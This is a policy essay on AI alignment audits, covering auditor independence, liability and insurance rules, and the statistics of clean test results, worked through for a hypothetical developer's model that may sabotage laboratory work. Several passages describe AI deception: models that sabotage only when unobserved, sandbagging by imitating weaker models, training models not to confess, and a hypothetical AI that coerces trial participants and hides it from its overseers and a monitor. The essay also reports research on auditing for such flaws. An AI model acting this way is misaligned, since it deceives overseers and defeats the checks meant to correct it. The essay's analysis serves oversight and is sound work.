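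An independent investigator may also depend on the company it is investigating because it can't afford the work without the company's help. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, describes METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, and the model it used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. This doesn't show that OpenAI influenced the findings.

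Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the danger and want auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable opinion, and observe waiting periods when moving between auditing and industry. They also call for other ways of paying auditors and for a body that can discipline them, modelled on the board Congress created in 2002 to oversee company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal.

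A two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, provides good evidence that such changes matter. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some plants, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors at random, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less.

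A legislature could fairly easily copy the random assignment and the central fund for AI audits. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because no one can reliably measure a model's hidden aims. But a regulator could occasionally give auditors a model with planted sabotage to see whether they find it.

### Readers may take limited assurance for approval

The other main objection is that people who rely on the grades will miss the distinctions between them. A hospital manager who learns that Harrow's model has "passed an independent audit with limited assurance" may remember only that it passed. California's legislators evidently foresaw a similar misunderstanding, because the state must publish notices that it does not endorse registered auditors or any AI system.

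Research on drug approval suggests the worry is justified. Schwartz and Woloshin (2011) surveyed 2,944 American adults and found that 39% believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs. A quarter believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

The same researchers also tested a remedy. They asked people to choose between two cholesterol drugs, one shown in trials to prevent heart attacks and the other shown only to lower cholesterol. With no explanation, 59% chose the first drug. When a short note explained that improved cholesterol does not always mean fewer heart attacks, 71% did. Harrow's certificate could carry a similar note, stating plainly that auditors had tested one kind of laboratory and could not tell how the model would behave in others. Some buyers would still misread it, just as 29% of the people who received the cholesterol note chose the less proven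 drug.

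## The view that liability and insurance should carry the remaining risk

Whatever a regulator decides about Harrow's model, some doubt will remain. Some legal scholars therefore want the law to settle who pays if the model does cause harm. A company that expects to pay for that harm has its own reason to look for hidden dangers and can judge how much testing is worth the money.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) describes the danger from frontier models as an externality, a harm that an activity imposes on other people. Governments can tax carbon emissions because they can estimate the damage each tonne does, but no one can measure how much risk a particular decision at an AI company adds. Weil expects much of the harm to be traceable to a particular model, so he would make the company pay when harm occurs. He adds that regulators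 are good at making companies follow established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to keep arbitrarily capable models safe, and companies that expect to pay for harm have a reason to find out.

Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, also appeals to some opponents of licensing. Dean Ball's draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), calls tort law "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to govern AI. Ball would keep the existing burdens of proof, whereas Weil wants new liability rules.

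### One hedged audit under four rules

Suppose Harrow releases its model after the hedged audit. A year later the model corrupts tissue results at a hospital laboratory, a kind of laboratory where the auditors never tested it, and patients suffer $20 million in losses. Before the release, Harrow could have bought a second audit, covering hospitals, for $300,000. Assume that acting on its results would have cut the chance of such a loss from 5% to 2%. That would have reduced the expected loss by 3% of $20 million, or $600,000, which is twice the audit's price. Whether Harrow had a reason to buy it depends on the liability rule.

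Under the ordinary rule, negligence, the patients must prove that Harrow failed to take reasonable care. One well-known test, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes as debated, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Harrow was careless by that test, because the precaution would have cost $300,000 and prevented $600,000 in expected harm. But the patients would need evidence for those figures, and no expert can say with much confidence how far an alignment audit reduces risk. If the patients can't prove carelessness, they bear the loss.

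Strict liability would make Harrow pay the $20 million however careful it had been. American law already treats people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers this way. Harrow could not use the clean result as a defence, but it would still have wanted the second audit, because the audit would have reduced its expected damages by $600,000. If the audit had cost $700,000, Harrow would have skipped it, and supporters of this view would say that was the right decision.

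A safe harbour protects developers from lawsuits if they pass an approved audit. If Harrow's first audit qualified, the patients would get nothing from Harrow, and their families, health insurers and public programmes would bear the cost. Harrow would have no financial reason to buy a second audit unless the safe harbour required one.

Compulsory insurance would require Harrow to buy cover, or post a bond to pay claims, before release. The insurer would pay the patients first and recover its costs through premiums. If it accepted the 5% estimate, it would charge at least $1 million a year. If it accepted an estimate of 2%, it could charge $400,000, so the second audit would again pay for itself. The insurer would also read the hedges before anyone was hurt and could ask for more tests.

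However, insurance depends on the liability rule behind it. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a report prepared for California's governor, that insurance "likely will not work without liability". If Harrow would win the patients' negligence suit, its insurer would owe them nothing, so it could charge a low premium even for a dangerous model.

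Strict liability for AI is still mostly a proposal in the United States. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes two obstacles: courts hesitate to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they typically stop applying strict liability to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it. Harrow keeps its model on its own servers, which might weaken the second obstacle. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would impose strict liability on frontier developers that cause catastrophic harm, but the hospital's losses would probably be too small to qualify.

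Strict liability could also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that it would greatly increase duplicate insurance. Patients who already have health cover would in effect pay for a second layer of cover through higher prices, and the extra cost might outweigh what they gained in safety.

### The audit report as evidence of care and of knowledge

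In a negligence suit, Harrow and the patients would both want the jury to read the audit.

Harrow would offer the audit as proof of care. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* says industry standards are already forming around third-party audits and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults). Van der Merwe and colleagues say courts generally treat a failure to follow such standards as strong evidence of negligence, so Harrow would be worse off with no audit. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the nuclear industry in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that thorough governance records can significantly reduce a company's exposure.

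The patients would use the same report as proof that Harrow knew of the risk. A company is usually not liable for harm it could not foresee, but Harrow's auditors had written that they could not exclude sabotage in other kinds of laboratory. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that an AI system's internal risk assessments can supply the probabilities for the cost comparison. A developer's audit could do the same if it contained numbers, so a cautious legal department has another reason to prefer a word like "low".

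The effect of the report's hedge would depend largely on what Harrow did after reading it. Harrow sold to a hospital without further testing, so the hedge helps the patients' case. If it had sold only to the kind of laboratory the auditors tested, the hedge would show that Harrow took the limits seriously.

Weil doubts that it would help them enough. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew that its safeguards were unlikely to hold. After a car accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would probably not consider whether Harrow should have released such a poorly understood model at all.

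Following standard practice is not a complete defence, though. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lacking a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. The court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. Everyone knew what a radio did, but Harrow's patients would have to name a missing precaution and show that it would have worked. That would be hard, because alignment research offers few precautions as dependable as a radio.

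Strict liability would remove this argument, because the patients would not have to prove fault. The patients would then have much less use for Harrow's hedges, and Harrow would have less reason to keep doubts out of writing.

### Should passing a regulatory test be a defence?

Supporters of safe harbours say a company that does everything the law requires should be able to rely on that compliance for legal protection. This protection might also persuade developers to accept audits they could otherwise refuse. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would give developers some immunity when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publish certain technical documents.

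In American law, FDA approval sometimes protects the maker of a medical product from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of a heart catheter barred a patient's suit over its design. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost an arm sue a drug company over a warning label that the FDA had approved. Congress had expressly overridden conflicting state requirements for medical devices, but not for prescription drugs.

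Van der Merwe and colleagues write that, unless a legislature decides otherwise, courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. California took a similar position in SB 813, under which meeting an audit standard is relevant but not conclusive.

California's position is better for alignment. A complete defence makes sense if the test would probably have caught the danger, but no current test for hidden aims is that reliable. A legislature that wants to reward audits could instead presume that a developer took reasonable care over whatever the audit covered, and let victims rebut the presumption by showing that the developer knew of a weakness. That presumption would not help Harrow in the hospital case, because its auditors had tested a different kind of laboratory.

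### Weil's punitive damages for uninsurable risk

Ordinary damages cannot deter developers from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt them or stop the courts from working. Weil would therefore make developers pay for the risk of such a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals that risk.

He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial that can't recruit enough people honestly. The system deceives and coerces participants, and hides this from its human overseers and a monitoring AI system. The drug then injures 100 people, each of whom suffers $100,000 in harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the 100 victims, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

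Weil acknowledges that existing law is an obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards that are many times the compensation. His would be 200 times, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. He thinks state courts could relax the recklessness requirement and legislatures could also act.

The jury would also need a numerical probability of catastrophe, which alignment auditors don't supply. An estimate of 0.1% would lower the punitive damages to $1 billion and one of 0.5% would raise them to $5 billion, but a rating of "low" is consistent with both. Weil answers that any regulator has to estimate the same risk, at least implicitly, and must do so earlier, before the system has failed in a revealing way. That is true, but a regulator can order a precaution based on a rough estimate, while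 an error in the jury's estimate changes the award proportionally.

Weil's proposal also depends on small accidents being much more common than catastrophes. He calculates that punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 revealing accidents for each catastrophe, but only up to ten times that loss if there are ten.

Developers might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely, as Weil concedes in a comment on the forum post *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. For example, Harrow could train petty deception out of its model and be left with one that deceives only when the stakes are high. Weil would make the award depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked, so that developers pay most for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. This would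 require auditors to measure that link, which they can't yet do.

### Harms larger than a company's assets

A company worth $1 billion loses everything whether it owes $2 billion or $200 billion. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law cannot give such a company a financial reason to prevent the larger harm, and would use regulation instead.

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy the model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough money to cover itself. He admits that this is partly regulation in advance. It resembles the rule that developers must prove safety, except that an insurer decides whether the proof is good enough.

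Developers might try to satisfy such a law through a "captive", an insurance company they own, which can leave them still carrying the risk. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, would bar pure captives and limit the requirement to catastrophic risks. He would also encourage a specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally one they own jointly, so that each would have a stake in the others' safety. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the article.

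Investors could supply some of the money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. In return, the developer pays them perhaps 10–14% a year, or less if independent auditors rate its safety highly. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would raise about $350–500 million. That is at most half the $1 billion in property damage that California counts as a catastrophe, although the proposal forecasts that the market will grow.

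The government could also cover the largest losses. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and caps their liability. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a comparable backstop for AI. Weil opposes a cap because it would relieve developers of the risks they most need to worry about. He thinks a cap made more sense for reactors, which regulators know how to make safe. A backstop without a cap might compensate victims while leaving developers fully liable, but no payment could make up for the loss of human control over AI.

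### Proving that the model caused the harm

The patients must also prove causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because victims may never learn that AI was involved and several companies may have shaped the system. A developer might also argue that a user who jailbroke the model broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow that defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, so that developers could not benefit from weak safeguards.

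Negligence law makes causation even harder to prove, because the patients must show that the missing precaution would have prevented their injuries. If a second audit would have cut the risk from 5% to 2%, it would have prevented three in five injuries, which narrowly meets the "more likely than not" standard. If it would have cut the risk only to 3%, it would still have been worth its price, but it would have prevented only two in five injuries, and the patients would ordinarily lose.

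Under strict liability, they would only need to show that the model's output led to the wrong treatment. Hospital records might establish that, and nobody would have to decide whether the model had sabotaged the work or made a mistake.

Legislators can ease the burden of proof further. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that American courts developed strict product liability in the mid-twentieth century partly because consumers struggled to prove manufacturers' negligence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, and member states must apply it from December 9, 2026. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can have the court presume it. Law professor Andrea Bertolini, quoted by CSIS, thinks the reform keeps the limitations that made the old directive largely ineffective.

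### What insurers offered and excluded in 2026

More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies took effect in January of that year. CSIS cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Some insurers may never use these exclusions. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to.

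Harrow could probably still find insurance for the hospital's losses. Some ordinary policies continued to cover bodily injury from AI defects, and specialist insurers offered limits of $25–50 million per customer. Munich Re sells a policy that pays when a model's measured performance falls below an agreed level. Such a policy could cover corrupted results whether or not the model had a hidden aim.

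The largest developers have a bigger gap between their insurance and their potential losses. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can pay. Anthropic's insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

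Insurers also have trouble turning hedged findings into a price. The broker Gallagher Re concluded in June that restricted access to frontier models and saturated benchmarks leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Cyber insurance is also a discouraging precedent. CSIS cites a 2025 study in which Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while asking too little about customers' security.

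If a law required developers to buy billions of dollars of insurance today, it would probably keep frontier models off the market, because insurers do not offer that much. If it let developers insure themselves, the richest could continue, but they would still hold the risk. A requirement of $50 million would be easier to meet, and that much insurance would pay for harm on the scale of the hospital's losses, but not for a catastrophe.

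## What a clean audit proves and where a pass line can be set

An insurer pricing Harrow's policy, an official deciding on its permit and a judge hearing a claim against it all need to know how much danger remains after a clean audit. Statistics can provide part of the answer. If a fault is occasional, such as a model corrupting one analysis in a thousand, a clean audit puts an upper limit on how often it happens. If the worry is a hidden aim, which a model either has or lacks, a clean audit lowers the probability that the model has one. Someone must then decide how much remaining danger is too much, and people who accept the same figures disagree about that.

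### How low a rate a clean record can show

Suppose a model corrupts a share p of its jobs at random. Its chance of completing n independent test jobs without corrupting any is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians set the upper limit on p at the value that would give a clean run only a 5% chance. Unless n is small, that limit is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI safety tests. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57%, or one in 174. Harrow's 500 clean jobs give a limit of 0.6%. If laboratories ran a million jobs a year at a rate just below that limit, nearly 6,000 would be corrupted.

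The auditors also have to notice the sabotage. If they catch only a share d of it, the limit rises to 3/(nd).

| Clean independent tests | Upper limit if auditors catch everything | Upper limit if auditors catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.017% |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 0.01% |

To show that its model sabotages fewer than 1 job in 10,000, Harrow would therefore need 30,000 clean tests, or 50,000 if its auditors miss two in five sabotaged jobs.

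These are 95% confidence limits, which means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such audits would have come back clean. Lawyers could easily mistake the 95% for a standard of proof, but it does not mean that Harrow's model has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

To find d, auditors need to run their tests on a model they know has the fault, which Kaur calls a positive control, and count how often the tests reveal it. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none publish the resulting rate. Without that rate, nobody can tell how strongly a clean result suggests that a model lacks the fault.

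Kaur nevertheless rejects the view that safety tests are close to worthless. Suppose an official wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers 1% or 0.5% of the time. A clean run of 520 prompts is substantial evidence for the lower rate, favouring it by a factor of about 14. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass this test 59% of the time.

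For rare harms, a single confirmed failure can also outweigh a clean run. In Kaur's comparison, the failure is stronger evidence than a clean run of 520 prompts only when the failure rate is below about 0.13%. An official worried about rare but severe harm should therefore pay more attention to one confirmed incident than to several hundred clean tests.

Better tests can partly replace more tests. In one of Kaur's invented examples, skilled testers can draw harmful behaviour out of 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign finds no harmful behaviour, it provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list aimed at a harm rate of 0.1%. But the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes, because each probe is based on the last answer and so they are not independent tests.

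### When the limit does not hold

The 3/n limit assumes independent tests, and auditors seldom write every test from scratch. Suppose Harrow's auditors built their 500 jobs from 20 templates, 25 from each, and results within a template were weakly correlated (0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical). The standard correction, which Kaur recommends as a first approximation, treats the 500 jobs as about 147 independent ones, which raises the limit from 0.6% to about 2%.

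It also matters whether the tester counts prompts or answers. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts drew an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful answers. That number is needed to support a claim about real use, because users receive individual answers.

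**Tests unlike real use.** Harrow's auditors tried one kind of laboratory, so their result sets an upper limit on the fault rate only for that kind. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the tests to real use, a clean record sets no upper limit on the rate customers will see. The fault could arise in situations that the auditors almost never tested but customers meet every day.

When Kaur compared two widely cited sets of test prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, and many of the prompts imitate attacks. The prompts may be closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

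Real use also gives a model many more attempts than a test does. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start an AI agent ten times at each step, and it fails all 40 times. They want to certify, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in use. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the clean record supports this claim for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports it for only 10. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than it was in the test, which testers cannot check from the test itself.

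**Different behaviour under test.** If Harrow's model sabotages work only when it is confident that nobody is watching, the auditors' d is zero, and no number of clean jobs gives a limit. Discarding the one-third of jobs that the model seemed to recognise as tests leaves 333 jobs and a limit of 0.9%. That limit is valid only if the model treated the remaining jobs as real and they resemble real work.

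Several years of clean audits would not prove that AI systems are aligned either. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that measured alignment can stay flat while true alignment falls towards zero, if detection gets worse as systems grow.

**Retraining until the model passes.** Suppose every version of Harrow's model sabotages 0.7% of jobs, slightly more than the limit that 500 clean jobs are supposed to establish. Each version has about a 3% chance of getting through 500 fresh jobs cleanly. If Harrow keeps retraining and tests twenty versions, none of them any better, the chance that at least one passes is about 45%. If one does, Harrow could truthfully report 500 clean jobs. If it reused the same jobs and trained on the ones the model had failed, a pass would mean even less, because the model might have learned only how to handle those jobs.

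The usual remedy is to hold back some test jobs until training has finished and use them only once. If the model fails, the auditors need a new set. A regulator should therefore ask how many versions the developer tested and how the last one performed.

A developer can also mislead itself by checking the results as they come in and stopping when they look good. An ordinary limit is valid only if the number of tests was fixed in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit that remains valid whenever the developer stops. This limit applies to the chance that the next output will contain a *new kind* of failure, which suits a developer that fixes each known kind as it goes. On records of real sessions with coding agents, the method gave tighter limits than a standard formula that does not account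 for repeated checking.

Li and colleagues still need tests drawn from real use, or from a source whose differences from real use they know. They also need a reliable way to tell whether an output contains a failure. They can use a cheap AI judge for some of the labeling if they check enough of its labels. But both the judge and the people checking it would miss sabotage that looks like an honest mistake.

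### From a clean audit to the chance of a hidden flaw

A rate is little help in judging a model that behaves well until the right moment to misbehave. An official worried about such a model has to start with a prior, an estimate of the danger made before seeing the audit.

Suppose she thinks one in ten models like Harrow's has a hidden tendency to sabotage. Suppose the audit finds 75% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be flawed. The audit would catch 75 of them and miss 25, and it would clear all 900 sound ones. That makes 925 clean audits, 25 of them for flawed models, so a clean audit leaves a 2.7% chance of a hidden flaw. If the prior is P and the detection rate is s, that chance is P(1 − s) / [P(1 − s) + (1 − P)].

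The prior matters as much as the audit. An official who put the danger at 30% before the audit would still put it at 9.7% after the same clean result. The judge who earlier put the danger at 30% *after* reading Harrow's audit could have started at 50% and trusted the audit to catch about 57% of flaws.

False alarms barely change the chance that a model with a clean audit has a flaw, but they matter a great deal to a developer whose model fails. If the audit also flagged 20% of sound models, a clean audit would leave a 3.4% chance of a flaw instead of 2.7%. But the audit would flag 255 of the 1,000 models, including 180 sound ones, so a law that blocked every flagged model would be wrong about seven times in ten.

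A second clean audit with the same detection rate would cut the 2.7% to 0.7% if it did not tend to miss the same flaws as the first. If it missed exactly the same flaws, it would add nothing. Harrow would therefore gain more from a second auditor who used a different method than from one who repeated the first audit.

### What audits of planted flaws have found

Researchers estimate detection rates by planting flaws in models and seeing whether auditors find them. The 75% in the example matches the result of an exercise that Marks and colleagues ran in March 2025. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the bad aim hidden in the model. Four teams are too few to give a reliable rate. By a standard calculation, three successes in four are compatible with a true detection rate from 19% to 99%. If the probability of danger was 10% before the audit, a clean result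 could therefore lower it to between 8.3% and 0.1%.

Later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the same exercise many times. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent working alone solved the Marks exercise 13% of the time. It often failed because it stuck to an early theory. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used the same exercise to develop the agents, so these rates may not carry over to other models.

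AuditBench, the set of 56 models with planted behaviours, shows how much the detection rate depends on how researchers plant the flaw. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. They also used two methods, one more effective than the other, to train models not to confess. On the easiest type of model, the automated investigator found 86.6% of the behaviours with the best tool. On the hardest type, it found an average of 22.2% across tools, and with nine of the twelve added tools it did worse than with ordinary conversation alone.

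The last column of the table applies each rate to a 10% prior and assumes no false alarms.

| Exercise | Share of attempts that found the flaw | Danger left after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, human teams | 3 of 4 | 2.7% |
| Anthropic, one agent on the same exercise | 13% | 8.8% |
| Anthropic, many agents pooled | 42% | 6.1% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, conversation only | 35.5% | 6.7% |
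| Sheshadri and colleagues, easiest type, best tool | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest type, average tool | 22.2% | 8.0% |

The AuditBench success rates are generous in one respect, because the investigator succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. A real auditor who gave a regulator ten guesses would still have to find out which was true. Every AuditBench model also had a planted behaviour, so the test could not measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

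Two other exercises did include benign models, with opposite results. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the one in which Anthropic caught its three planted saboteurs and cleared two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to judge the five models. On their own, the agent's summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had caught the other two from what they said in individual transcripts, but that evidence disappeared when it averaged thousands of them. If a law had relied on an overall audit score, those two saboteurs would have passed.

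Catching all three saboteurs is encouraging, although a method that caught only 37% of saboteurs would do as well one time in twenty. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50%, but above zero, for the benign models. Those estimates were good enough to sort the five models correctly, but an official who blocked any model with more than a 5% chance of danger might still have blocked all five.

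The UK AI Security Institute and its partners set a harder task in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). In the main game, one team trained two models to sandbag, or hide their abilities, by imitating a weaker model. It also gave the models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the two sandbaggers among five models. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three benign models. With 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues warn that five models are too few to yield a detection rate, but the false alarms are a good reason not to assume that audits raise none.

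They also found that removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved the benign models too, so improvement after training did not reliably identify a sandbagger. A regulator could require this training before every capability test without first deciding which models were sandbagging, but it would have no comparable remedy for an aim that nobody has identified.

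*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that uses training to find flaws. The researchers built five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers, and five comparison models without this behaviour. Ten kinds of prompting attack drew out the bad behaviour equally often from both groups. The researchers then trained each model on blatant examples of a behaviour while letting only a small part of the model change. Models that already had the behaviour learned it faster, and this difference distinguished the two models in all five pairs. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model they were built on.

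Kane and colleagues' method would give Harrow's auditors a second method that is unlike conversation and so may have different blind spots. But the auditors would have to guess roughly which behaviour to look for. Kane and colleagues chose AuditBench models that showed their behaviour clearly. They did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit, and nobody yet has a detection rate to put into the formula.

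All of these flaws are artificial, and it is unclear which way that biases the results. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that narrow training may leave traces that make a planted flaw easier to find than one that emerged gradually. But Taylor and colleagues point out that models deliberately trained to sandbag may be harder to catch than accidental sandbaggers, partly because they do not have to reason about sandbagging where a monitor could read it.

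### Setting the line by the cost of each error

Suppose everyone accepts 2.7% as the danger left in Harrow's model. Whether that is low enough depends on how costly a false pass and a false fail would each be. The expected cost is lower if the official blocks the model whenever the probability of danger exceeds

C(false fail) / [C(false fail) + C(false pass)],

where C is the cost of each error.

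Suppose a needless delay would cost Harrow and its customers $1 million. If releasing a dangerous model would cost $99 million, the line is 1/100, or 1%, and Harrow's model fails. If it would cost $20 million, as in the hospital case, the line is 1/21, or about 4.8%, and the model passes. The verdict changes when a false pass costs 36 times as much as a false fail. Two officials who agree about the audit, the prior and the arithmetic could therefore reach opposite verdicts if one thinks a false pass is 20 times as bad as a false fail and the other thinks it is 99 times as bad.

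A legal standard of proof implies a judgment about how bad it is to pass a dangerous model compared with failing a safe one, whether or not the legislature had one in mind. If the government must show that danger is more likely than not, the line is 50%, which makes sense on this calculation only if the two errors are equally bad. If Harrow must show with 90% certainty that its model is safe, the line is 10%, which implies that passing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as failing a safe one. At 2.7%, Harrow's model passes both tests.

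This is the main numerical disagreement between people who want developers to prove safety and people who want the government to prove danger. Each side can be right about some models. A single pass line for all models would be too strict for a laboratory assistant or too lax for a system that could help someone build a weapon.

For a catastrophe, the formula soon requires more than any audit can provide. If a false pass is a million times as bad as a false fail, a model can pass only if its chance of having a flaw is below about one in a million. Starting from a 10% prior, an audit would have to catch about 99.999% of flaws to meet that line. Kaur finds the same problem with harm rates. If a false pass is 100 times as bad and the prior odds are even, clearing a model of a 1% harm rate, where the alternative is half that rate, takes 915 clean prompts. Clearing it of a 0.01% rate takes 92,097.

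The formula also assumes that the official must choose between blocking and releasing the model. Near the pass line, another test or a conditional approval will usually be better than either.

### How laboratories decide when a measurement is uncertain

Testing laboratories have long had to give pass-or-fail answers from imperfect measurements. Their international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, requires a laboratory that declares a product within a limit to state its "decision rule", meaning how it allowed for measurement uncertainty. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), published by ILAC, the global association of laboratory accreditation bodies, explains the main options.

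Suppose Harrow's permit allows unexplained errors in at most 1% of analyses. Laboratory staff repeat 1,000 analyses by hand and find six such errors. The measured rate is 0.6%, plus or minus about 0.5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.1%. The table shows the outcome under three rules for this result and for a measured rate of 1.2% with the same uncertainty.

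| Decision rule | Highest measured rate that passes | Measured 0.6% | Measured 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: ignore the uncertainty | 1.0% | Pass | Fail |
| Doubt counts against the developer | 0.5% | Fail | Fail |
| Doubt counts for the developer | 1.5% | Pass | Pass |

Metrologists call the gap between the legal limit and the line a laboratory applies a "guard band". The safety margin in the EU's Code of Practice is essentially a guard band of unspecified width. China's pass marks for the content of answers work like the simple rule. Under that rule, a product that measures exactly at the limit may have up to a 50% chance of being over it, which is why ILAC also calls the rule "shared risk".

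ILAC also describes a four-grade rule, under which 0.6% would be a "conditional pass" and 1.2% a "conditional fail". A regulator that prefers graded findings could copy it, but would still have to say what each conditional grade requires.

In ILAC's enforcement examples, doubt favours the accused. Police must be highly confident that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. The World Anti-Doping Agency adds a guard band to its limit, so an athlete who measures slightly over does not fail. Harrow could fairly ask for the same treatment if the state wanted to fine it, and a regulator could fairly insist that doubt count against Harrow when it applied for permission to sell. The same 0.6% would then pass in the penalty case and fail in the application, without contradiction.

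Giving the developer the benefit of the doubt also rewards imprecise measurement. If staff had repeated only 100 analyses, the uncertainty would be about 1.5 points, and Harrow could pass with a measured rate of up to 2.5%. The anti-doping agency avoids this by setting one guard band for all laboratories, regardless of their precision. An AI regulator could do the same or require a minimum number of tests.

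The same measurement can pass under one rule and fail under another, so ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before anyone measures. Anthropic's influence-campaign result shows why the order matters, because the company called it inconclusive after seeing the score.

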